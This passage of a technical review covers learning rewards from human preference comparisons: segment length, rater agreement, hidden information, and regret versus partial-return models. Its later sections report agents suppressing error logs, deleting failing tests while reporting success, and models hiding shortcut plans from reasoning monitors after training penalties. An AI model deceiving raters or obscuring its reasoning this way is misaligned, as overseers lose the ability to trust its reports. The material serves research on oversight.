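$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the segment length in steps.
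- N is the number of steps the rater watches before each update of the policy, which makes N/2L pairs.
- γ is the discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ).
- δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the limit.
- ν is the largest error the rater can make in guessing the future.

The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values can differ from the true mean. If the values span a range R, the limit is R√(log(2/δ)/2n). Setting R = 1/(1 − γ) and n = N/2L gives the term above. This term grows with L because there are fewer segments to average. The second term is the rater's error about the future, which shrinks with L because of discounting.

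With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ν = 5, the largest possible total is 10, so the rater's guess can be wrong by half the full scale.

| Segment length L | Sampling error, N = 10,000 | Error from the rater's guess | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.94 | 2.54 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 34 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
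| 46 | 1.30 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 0.61 |

The best segment length is about 35 steps when the rater watches 10,000 steps and about 46 when the rater watches 100,000. A tenfold increase in budget therefore lengthens the best segment by only a third. In this example, going too short is also worse than going too long. With the smaller budget, cutting the length from 34 steps to 10 doubles the limit, while increasing it to 100 raises the limit by half.

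The best length depends much more on how far ahead the task requires people to look than on the budget. If γ is 0.99, rewards a hundred steps away still count for more than a third of their value. With N = 10,000 and a guess that can again be wrong by half the scale, the best length rises to about 200 steps. A rater who can predict the future well needs to see less. With γ = 0.9 and ν = 1, about 15 steps are enough.

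The formula gives an upper bound on the error, so the length that minimises the bound may not minimise the error itself. The formula also assumes that the program can read the rater's scores directly, but the program gets only one-bit answers, which become predictable when the gap is large. Finally, it assumes that viewing time depends only on the number of steps, although the 2017 raters also needed time to get oriented. This last omission matters little, since adding orientation time equal to 20 steps per clip moves the best length in the first example only from 34 to 36.

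### Simulated tests of segment length

SP3O trains the policy directly from preferences, without a reward model. It shows each pair of segments to a simulated rater 50 times and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the share of votes into a difference between the segments' scores. For example, if one segment gets 44 of the 50 votes, the difference is about 2. The algorithm then makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely, by an amount that depends on this difference.

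Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that use whole trajectories (Online DPO, P3O and ZPG) on three simulated robots. They examined how the average reward per step changed as the horizon grew. None of these methods uses a reward model. The simulated rater saw about the same number of steps for SP3O as for Online DPO and P3O.

| Robot | SP3O (segments) | Methods using whole trajectories |
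|---|---|---|
| Ant | Improved | Online DPO improved, P3O stayed flat, ZPG got worse |
| Half-cheetah | Stayed constant | P3O stayed constant, Online DPO and ZPG got worse |
| Swimmer | Improved | All three got worse |

SP3O ran with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. On each robot, at least one of these lengths beat every other method at the longest horizon. A separate test on the half-cheetah used 1,000-step trajectories, eight segment lengths from 5 to 40, and six viewing budgets. The best length increased with the budget, as the formula predicts.

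These results probably overstate how well segments would work with people. The simulated rater scored a segment by adding the discounted rewards that the robot went on to collect, whereas a person who sees only the clip would have to guess how the attempt continued. The method also needs a very large number of answers. With 1,000-step trajectories and 20-step segments, matching the viewing budget of the whole-trajectory methods takes 2,250 pairs per update. At 50 votes per pair and 100 updates, that makes 11.25 million votes, compared with the 700 human answers Christiano and colleagues used for each robot task. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the method to cases where feedback is easy to obtain.

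They also trained a language model to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other methods compared complete continuations of a prompt. As the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other methods reduced it more slowly. A program again scored the toxicity, but this time it didn't need to know what came next, because a toxic sentence is toxic on its own. Short segments suit tasks like this, where a fault is visible as soon as it occurs.

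Two other experiments varied segment length while keeping a reward model. *LEMUR* tested segments of 1, 35 and 50 steps on a simulated cheetah, with 300 queries for each of two simulated raters. Learning was faster at first with the shorter segments but levelled off after about 200,000 training steps, and the 50-step segments overtook them. Since the number of queries was fixed, a rater would have had to watch 50 times as much behaviour with 50-step segments as with single steps. The experiment shows that longer segments make each answer more useful, which agrees with the 2017 finding, but not that the benefit justifies the extra time.

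Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, compared segments of 50 and 200 steps to test whether their method could cope with longer segments, which give human raters more context. Performance was about the same at both lengths. But the rater was a program that always preferred the segment with the higher total reward, so longer segments could not confuse it as they might a person, and it had no use for the extra context. The result shows that the learning algorithm can handle 200-step segments, but not whether people can.

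At the other extreme, single steps can be too short. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that if people judge by partial return, even an unlimited number of comparisons between single steps may not be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. For instance, such comparisons can't reveal how a rater weighs a reward now against one later, because no option contains both.

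### Do people agree about longer clips?

*RoboGaze* (2026) has human data over a much wider range of lengths. Its 914 AI-generated videos of robots handling objects last from 5 to 149 seconds. Two annotators with robotics training independently marked every visible failure in each video, such as a dropped object or a hand passing through a cup. The table gives their agreement on whether a clip contained any failure, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column shows how well the marked time spans overlapped when both annotators found the same failure (1 means identical spans).

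| Clip duration | Clips | Agreement on failure (κ) | Overlap of time spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds or less | 619 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 15–40 seconds | 165 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 40–80 seconds | 95 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| More than 80 seconds | 35 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The annotators watched each clip more than once, replayed suspicious moments in slow motion, and spent about 24 times the clip's duration on each pass. Raters who watch once and press a button might well disagree more. Labelling a one-minute clip took five to six times as long as labelling a ten-second one, so here too labelling time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

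Clip length may not be the only cause of the decline. Videos of two-armed robots were the longest, and different video generators produced clips of different lengths, so long and short clips also differed in content. Only 35 clips lasted more than 80 seconds. κ also depends on how common failures are. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, κ is 0.64 when half the clips contain a failure, but 0.39 when nine in ten do. Longer clips allow more time for something to go wrong, so a higher failure rate could explain some of the decline.

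The task also differs from preference learning, because *RoboGaze* asked people to find failures in single videos rather than choose the better of two. Someone comparing two long clips can overlook a brief slip and still pick the better one if the difference in quality is large. But they also have to remember the first clip while watching the second, or follow both at once. The study gives a reason to expect less reliable judgements of long clips, but its results can't be used to estimate how many preferences would change.

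### Whole trajectories or segments

The best argument for showing a whole trajectory is that it contains the outcome. In the table-clearing example, the robot piles up the glasses at second 210 and the pile collapses at second 400. A clip must last at least 191 seconds to show both events, and a clip that short must also start at the right moment. If the program cuts clips at random from the ten-minute recording, those just longer than the delay will nearly always miss either the cause or the effect. Only about 2.5% of 200-second clips show both, compared with 37% of 300-second clips and 100% of 400-second clips.

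This does less damage than it might seem to, as long as some other clip shows the collapse. Raters will vote against that clip, and the reward model will then give broken glasses a low score. Because the agent tries to maximise its total score over the whole trajectory, it can learn by trial and error that piling leads to breakages, even if no rater sees the connection.

Short clips make it harder to learn *how* bad the outcome is. Suppose piling up the glasses saves time worth 6 points over the whole trajectory. If the reward model scores the collapse at −4, the agent will pile them up, and if it scores the collapse at −8, the agent will carry them two at a time. But in either case, raters will prefer an uneventful clip to one with a collapse. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will do so 98% of the time for a gap of 4 and 99.97% of the time for a gap of 8. In 50 comparisons, that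 is the difference between about one dissenting vote and none, which an occasional misclick would hide. Raters can judge the trade-off directly if they compare a quick run that ends in broken glass with a slow run that doesn't.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a different reason for using whole trajectories. Two segments may start and end in different states. One may begin with a cluttered table and end with most of the work done, while the other begins with an easy table and ends in a mess. People consider these differences when they compare segments, but the sum of rewards within each segment (its partial return) leaves them out. The paper cites the finding of Knox and colleagues that segment regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible, predicts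 human choices better than partial return does. If two trajectories start and end in the same states, these differences disappear, and total reward becomes a more reliable guide to which one people prefer.

This argument applies mainly to simulated raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program to generate preferences, and calculating segment regret would have taken too much computation in their tasks. Comparing whole trajectories let them use total reward instead without departing too far from how people choose. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to work out which steps determined each preference, and they suspect that this difficulty caused some of the noise in their results.

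For a task like clearing a table, it seems sensible to combine short clips with whole runs. Short clips take little time to compare and can teach the reward model what a good grasp or a careless movement looks like, while a smaller number of whole runs can show how raters weigh speed against damage. Six hundred comparisons of 20-second clips, watched one after the other, would take under 7 hours, and 30 comparisons of ten-minute runs would take 10 hours. The Bradley–Terry formula can use both kinds of answer, as long as the two options in each pair are the same length. The whole runs would also need a scale factor, because a sum over 600 steps otherwise implies far more certainty than people have. Assmus and colleagues multiplied the summed difference between two trajectories by 10/H, where H is the horizon, so that the same average gap per step gave the same probability at every horizon.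 With a gap of 0.1 per step over 600 steps, this reduces the difference from 60 to 1 and the predicted preference from near certainty to 73%.

Even a few comparisons of whole runs may be too many for a person if the runs are very long. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tasks, an agent controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin over 5,760 steps and observes 96 numbers at each step. A program can quickly add up the rewards in two such runs, but a person would need to see the runs in a much more readable form to compare them.

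## Making behaviour understandable to the rater

Making a long run readable means leaving things out, and a rater can't judge what isn't shown. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robot tasks whose standard versions penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. They removed the penalty because torques aren't directly visible in a video. That was reasonable for an experiment, but on a real robot, strain that the rater can't see still wears out the motors.

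A coloured bar beside the video could display the torque, but the rater would still have to follow it while watching the arm, and would need to know how much wear is acceptable to save a second. To judge well, the rater therefore needs to be shown the relevant facts, be able to follow them, and know what matters. If a glass chips out of view behind the table-clearing robot, the rater needs another camera. If the chip is visible for half a second in ten minutes of video, a slow replay may be enough. A rater who doesn't know whether the owner minds wet glasses being stacked needs instructions, and perhaps some training in applying them.

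OpenAI's 2017 post on the method describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters had trouble judging depth in the scene, so training steered the hand to a position between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers then drew thick white lines into the scene to make depth easier to judge.

### How hidden facts change what the agent learns

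*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens. In its main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver and can either stop there, for 0 points, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success is worth 10 points and failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

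A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping. If a rater who sees that log thinks the two explanations are equally likely, its expected value to the rater is ½ × (−6) + ½ × 0 = −3. If the installation succeeds half the time, the agent's options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
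| Installs with errors suppressed | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Stops | 0 | −3 |

The reward model learns the last column, so the agent learns to suppress errors, even without any intention to deceive. It leaves errors visible again only if the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, because a silent log then looks worse to the rater than a visible failure.

To state this generally, write τ for a trajectory, O(τ) for what the rater sees of it, and G(τ) for its true return. B(τ′ | O(τ)) is the probability that the rater gives to τ′ after seeing O(τ). The return as it appears to the rater is

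$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but judge by G_obs, then even unlimited comparisons teach the program G_obs instead of G. Let J(π) and J_obs(π) be the averages of G and G_obs when the agent follows policy π. The rater's errors on one trajectory are

$$E^+(\tau)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)),\qquad E^-(\tau)=\max(0,\;G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

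E⁺ measures overestimation and E⁻ underestimation, and a bar over either means its average under a policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two effects, where π* is the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The agent looks better because raters overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). Raters underestimate the agent less, but it achieves less.

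Suppressing errors is deceptive inflation. It raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 2.5 to 3.5.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the identity J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, which holds for any policy. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, π*, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher Ē⁺ than π*, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower Ē⁻, which is overjustification.

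The second example produces both effects. The agent can install NumPy, a mathematics library, or skip the job. The log records only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as skipping. The agent can switch on a long log that proves success, but the user would rather not see it. Suppose success is worth 5 points, failure −1 and skipping 0, the long log subtracts 1 point when the installation succeeds, and half of all attempts succeed. A trusting rater is 90% sure that a log with no failures means success, and a suspicious rater is only 10% sure.

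| What the agent does | True average value | To the trusting rater | To the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When raters are trusting, the agent skips the job and gets credit for it, and when they are suspicious, it does the job but gives up half a point of real value to convince them. A table-clearing robot might similarly hold every glass up to the camera. No level of trust leads the agent to the best choice, doing the job with the normal log, because skipping the job leaves the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

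These results assume that the rater's beliefs don't depend on the agent's actual policy. If the rater were a perfect reasoner who knew the policy, J_obs would equal J, but the rater could also work out the policy's average return without watching anything. Real raters fall between these two cases. They may notice that installations with silent logs keep failing, but only if someone tells them how those installations ended.

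### What knowledge of raters' beliefs can recover

Ordinary reward learning treats every answer as a judgement of what actually happened. A program that is also given what the rater *believed* had happened can infer the reward more accurately. In the NumPy example, comparisons of other logs show that skipping has a value of 0. If the suspicious rater thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success and values that log at 0.5, success must be worth 5. The program can then work out that the normal log is best.

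A rater's answers don't always determine the return G. The rater's beliefs can be written as a matrix B, with one row for each possible observation, so that B·G lists the values the rater assigns. If some change G′ to the return satisfies B·G′ = 0, then G and G + G′ lead to the same answers. Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the set of such changes that a reward on individual states can produce. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so raters' answers determine only a weighted average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed, and undervalues ordinary success enough to keep that average the same, fits the answers just as well and teaches the agent to suppress errors.

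Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of learning on four versions of the examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs the program knew. Ordinary learning chose a wrong policy every time. Learning that took account of the beliefs chose the right one in three cases, though some ambiguity remained in one of these and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs of the rater cause only small errors in the estimated return.

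However, nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible ten-minute run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. This assumption also covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it. In one example, a rater looks at four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The rater never believes that a hole is present, so the answers contain no information about holes, and a reward function that favours holes fits the answers perfectly.

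Adding a fifth piece of code with the same features, in which the rater does notice the hole, solves the problem. The difference between the rater's scores for the two pieces shows how much the rater marks code down for a hole, and the program can subtract that amount from the score of the piece where the rater missed it. But this works only if the program can detect that the rater missed the hole. Lang and Forré suggest that a capable AI model could imitate the rater's understanding, perhaps if prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or that an earlier, less capable version of the model could stand in for the rater. Neither proposal has been tested, and an AI model that recognises a hole may have difficulty representing how the code looks to someone who doesn't.

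Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that someone must specify the possible beliefs by hand, which isn't practical in open-ended tasks. They train a monitor to search the full trajectory for deception, with a separate verifier to check its claims. Neither approach deals with harm that appears only after the trajectory ends. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which people mispredict later effects.

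### Replaying two runs side by side

Showing raters more is usually simpler than modelling their false beliefs. Side-by-side replay means raters don't have to remember the first run, but it splits their attention, and there seems to be little direct evidence on whether it works better than showing long runs one after the other. Replay should be easier to follow if both runs begin in the same situation. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed pairs of robot runs with the same start, goal and obstacles. For table-clearing, it may also help to align the videos by subtask instead of by elapsed time, with a visible timer so that a slow robot doesn't look as fast as a quick one.

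The closest evidence on how people examine two options comes from text. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred two chatbot replies and had people uncover the words with a mouse, to record what they read. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. They skipped about 22 words of the reply they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly towards the end. If people stop early in replies that average only about 140 words, they will probably also skip parts of a ten-minute video, where the end often contains the outcome. Showing the final state of the table first would guard against raters missing the outcome, but a tidy table might make them pay less attention to how the robot got there.

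People reread something in 54% of the trials, and this was more common among those who agreed with each other. Switching repeatedly between the two replies was more common among those who disagreed. Rereading may improve judgements, or people may reread for different reasons in easy and hard cases. A replay tool should make it easy to go back, but the study doesn't show that making everyone do so would raise agreement.

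### Finding the key moments

A program can search a long recording for the moments that matter, instead of replaying everything. Islam and Song (2026) tested this on AI judges in *PLAYLISTEVAL*, using collections of about 100 hours of video. Each query contained a question and two answers that differed in visual details, and the evidence came from two widely separated parts of the collection. The judges couldn't take in 100 hours at once, so they received 128 frames. One method spaced the frames evenly, about one every 47 minutes. The other, retrieval, ranked 30-second pieces of video by their similarity to the question and took two frames from each of the top 64.

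Retrieval raised the AI judges' accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points. The best judge still chose the intended answer only 75.4% of the time, while people agreed with it in 93.0% of a sample of 152 pairs. The main difficulty was finding the evidence, since the best retrieval method found the right segments only 37.9% of the time. Higher resolution and more thinking barely helped. Retrieval might help people less than it helped the AI judges, because a person can also skim the recording and notice when something is missing.

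Preference queries such as "Which robot did better?" are even harder in one respect, because they don't describe what to look for, whereas each question in *PLAYLISTEVAL* did. Someone has to supply a list of searches, such as breakages, spills and near misses, and that list won't include unexpected failures. For the pile of glasses that collapses, the search must also return the moment when the robot built the pile, so that the rater can see what caused the accident.

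It therefore makes sense to add a few random clips to those the search finds. Suppose a failure is visible for five seconds of a ten-minute run. A random 20-second clip has about a 4% chance of including any of it, and ten such clips have about a 35% chance. That is too low to rely on in any single comparison, but over hundreds of runs the random clips would show what kinds of failure the search keeps missing.

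### Asking for reasons

When a rater prefers a run "because nothing broke", the reason shows what they believe happened as well as what they value. If a sensor recorded a breakage, the program can show the rater that moment and collect a new answer. Without the reason, the program would record a preference for the run and might give breakages a higher score.

Nayak and colleagues use reasons more directly, by training the reward model to predict them. Raters compared two runs of a simulated off-road robot and ticked their reasons for preferring one, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A neural network turned each step into a set of internal features. One output used these features to score the step, and another averaged them over the run to predict which reasons the rater had ticked. Training reduced the errors from both outputs together, with the error on reasons given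 a weight of 0.2. Because the outputs share features, training the network to predict "safe clearance" pushes it to represent distance from obstacles, which the scoring output can then use.

With 350 answered queries, a policy trained on the task's own reward plus the learned human reward reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. This difference by itself doesn't show what the reasons contributed, since plain preferences might have helped as much. The network also received measurements such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it didn't have to learn them from video. Reasons can't make up for a fact that neither the rater nor the program observes. A fixed list of reasons may also lead raters to tick the closest option when their real reason is missing.

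### AI-written summaries

A written summary could reduce a ten-minute run to a minute's reading. In the theory above, the summary takes the place of O(τ), so anything it leaves out becomes a hidden fact. In the earlier case, piling up the glasses saves time worth 6 points and the collapse loses 8, so a rater who sees everything will favour the robot that carries the glasses two at a time. If summaries mention the collapse in only 70% of runs, and raters take silence to mean nothing broke, the average penalty for the collapse falls to 5.6 points. This is less than the 6 gained, so the robot learns to pile up the glasses. Any rate of mention below 75% has this effect.

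Training the robot can make the omissions more frequent. If the summariser tends to miss breakages in the corner of the picture, a robot that breaks glasses there scores higher than one that breaks them elsewhere, so its policy will shift towards breaking them there. A summariser that mentioned 95% of breakages in a test before training may therefore mention far fewer afterwards.

The agent shouldn't write the summary that its own reward depends on. Lang and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis by assuming that the agent can affect what raters see only through what happens in the environment. Their example of the excluded case is an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing when they aren't. Having a separate model write the summary removes the most direct incentive to make the agent's behaviour look better than it was. That model can also follow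 a fixed checklist (breakages, spills, unfinished work) and link each statement to a moment in the video. Raters can use the links to check the statements, but the links won't show them what the summary has left out.

Leaving out details isn't always harmful. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that shares a person's goals may sometimes do best by limiting what the person sees. One reason is that some people may choose better with less detail. A short summary could help a tired rater in the same way, but only if the summariser knows which details matter, which is what the comparison was meant to find out.

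Researchers can check summaries by having some raters watch complete runs and measuring how often their choices differ from those based on summaries. If summaries reverse the choice in 10% of pairs, a sample of 30 pairs has a 96% chance of containing at least one reversal. Watching all 30 pairs takes about ten hours. Raters would sometimes disagree even if they all watched the full runs, so a second group should also watch them to provide a baseline.

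### Should raters judge written reasoning?

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal facts that aren't visible in a log. For example, an agent might write that it can't fix a failing test and will delete it, then report only that all tests pass in its final message. Showing raters the reasoning would seem to make such facts visible to them.

The difficulty is that the agent writes this text and training can change it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when an automated monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The stated intentions largely disappeared, but the model went on cheating. Google describes a similar case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), in which a training run accidentally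 penalised the model for taking shortcuts by applying the penalty to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning, and Baker and colleagues also advise against strong training pressure directly on the reasoning.

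Neither case tested this with human raters, but their votes could have a similar effect. If raters read an agent's plan to delete the test and vote against the run, training makes the agent less likely to delete the test, but also less likely to write down such a plan. An agent that deletes the test without writing about it may get a better vote than one that reveals its plan.

For this reason, raters whose answers train the agent should probably judge its actions and results without seeing its reasoning. Raters need a good record of the actions, such as the files changed, tests run and errors suppressed. Other reviewers can read the reasoning to look for shortcuts that the record misses. If they find one, developers can include the missing action in future records, or repair the task so the shortcut no longer works. Lowering that run's score would be simpler, but it would again reward the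 agent for leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

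## Deciding what a preference measures

Even with a good record of both runs, a rater has to decide what counts as better, and fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how the rater decided. Suppose a rater votes against the 20-second clip in which the robot piles wine glasses on top of the plates, although nothing breaks during the clip. If the model is fitted on the assumption that raters add up the rewards inside a clip, the vote can only be explained by lower scores for the steps in that clip, so the model learns that piling is bad in itself. If it is fitted on the assumption that raters judge the robot's decisions, a large penalty for glass that breaks later explains the same vote. The two rewards lead to different behaviour in a house with plastic cups, where a collapsing pile does no harm.

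### Partial return and segment regret

Most systems assume that raters judge by partial return, as in the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier. If Σ(σ) is the partial return of a segment σ, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of Σ(A) − Σ(B). Knox and colleagues proposed segment regret as an alternative. It needs two more quantities. V\*(s) is the highest return that any policy can expect from state s onwards, where a state is the whole situation at one step, such as the position of the robot and every plate. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and then acting as well as possible. Segment regret adds up the difference:

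$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The best available action adds nothing to this sum, and any worse action adds a positive amount. The chance of preferring A is the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A). If transitions are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result, then Q\*(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + V\*(s_{t+1}), where r_t is the reward at step t. The values of the states in between cancel, which leaves

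$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\big[\Sigma(\sigma)+V^*(s_L)\big]$$

So regret depends on the partial return and also on how promising the situation was at the start and end of the segment.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments last two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2, but one moves towards the goal and the other moves away. If both start five steps from the goal, V\* at the start is −5. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return model predicts that raters will split evenly, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the segment that moves towards the goal.

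In another example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other segment, a car starts in danger of crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape.

| Segment | Best possible return at the start | Partial return | Best possible return at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
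| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the partial return model, more than 99% of raters would prefer the car that is about to crash. Few people would answer this way unless told to. The contractors in 2017 were in fact told to consider only events they saw in the clip.

### What unlimited answers can recover

Knox and colleagues also worked out what a program could learn from unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length. They call a preference model *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits those answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. The regret model is identifiable. Regret is zero for segments that contain only optimal actions and positive for all others, so raters never prefer another segment to an optimal one more than half the time. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are best in each state, which determines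 the optimal policies. The proof holds with or without random errors in the answers.

The partial return model can fail even when raters make no errors. Suppose a robot can choose a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble that wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking on average, but it wouldn't be if a win were worth only 9. In both cases, an error-free rater who judges by partial return prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. The rater's answers are therefore the same whether or not the robot should gamble. A rater who judges by regret prefers the gamble, win or lose, exactly when it is the better decision.

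In principle, random errors can show how large a gap is, because raters make fewer of them when it is large. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts that about one vote in 60,000 will go against the win if the reward for winning is 11, and about one in 8,000 if it is 9, so detecting the difference would take a huge number of answers. In simulations of a gamble with a reward of 1,000 or −50, learning by regret reached a near-optimal policy in all ten small grids, while learning by partial return did not reach one in any of them, even with 3,000 noisy answers per grid.

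Error-free answers can also mislead when no chance is involved. Suppose one way of finishing a job takes a single step with a penalty of 10, and another takes two steps with a penalty of 4 each. The slower way is better, because its penalties total 8. It would be worse if each step had a penalty of 6. Comparisons of single steps can't distinguish these two cases, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10. Longer segments solve this particular case, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed segment length.

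Another failure occurs, even with noisy answers, in tasks that can end at different times. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison between equally long segments, which is harmless if every trajectory has the same number of steps. But suppose a table-clearing robot receives a reward of −1 per step until the table is clear. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the robot does best by never finishing, for example by continually moving the last fork around.

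Earlier systems dealt with the constant by rescaling the rewards, as Christiano and colleagues did, or by making every attempt last equally long, among other methods. Knox and colleagues instead set the reward after the end of the task to zero and include some segments that end early. They call this method imperfect because it assumes that raters also see no value in the time after the task ends. An owner who wants the robot to start on the laundry next, for example, would value that time.

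The third failure is that comparisons of single steps give no information about the discount factor if raters judge by partial return. If raters judge by regret, the discount factor affects even these comparisons, because V\* and Q\* include future rewards.

### A test with human raters

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gains $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep, and both events end the game. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares contain coins that add $1 or roadblocks that subtract $1. Participants learned the rules, practised driving, and compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers recruited 143 people online. They excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

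Both preference models received the game's true rewards, and the researchers fitted only a scale factor. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Partial return therefore gave the answers people chose a probability of 54% on average (geometric mean), and regret gave them 56%. Regret was better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs for which the two models make different predictions, so the result doesn't show how often the choice of model would matter for ordinary clips.

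They then fitted a more flexible model with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula, and its loss was 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 on the partial return, the weight was 0.94 on the value of the end state and 0.53 on the value of the start state. The regret formula sets both to 1. People apparently gave the end state almost as much weight as the regret model assumes, but gave the start state only about half as much.

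The choice of model had a larger effect on the policies, especially when there were few answers. With roughly 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. These results included extra pairs with segments that ended early, which the researchers had collected to help the partial return model. When they removed the early-ending segments, the partial return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. Knox and colleagues attribute the partial return model's low score to the added-constant problem.

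Simulations on 100 random grids also favoured regret when each model learned from answers that followed its own rule. With 300 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies on 97 grids and the partial return model on 86. But with error-free answers, the two did about equally well once segments were 20 steps long. A wrong assumption about the answers also hurt the partial return model less, since it learned more from answers based on regret than the regret model did from answers based on partial return.

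### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why systems built on partial return can work even if people judge by regret. The *optimal advantage* of an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Segment regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. Both preference models therefore apply the logistic function to a difference between two sums of step scores, and the standard training procedure is the same for both. If raters judge by regret, the network learns an advantage, which the program then uses as a reward.

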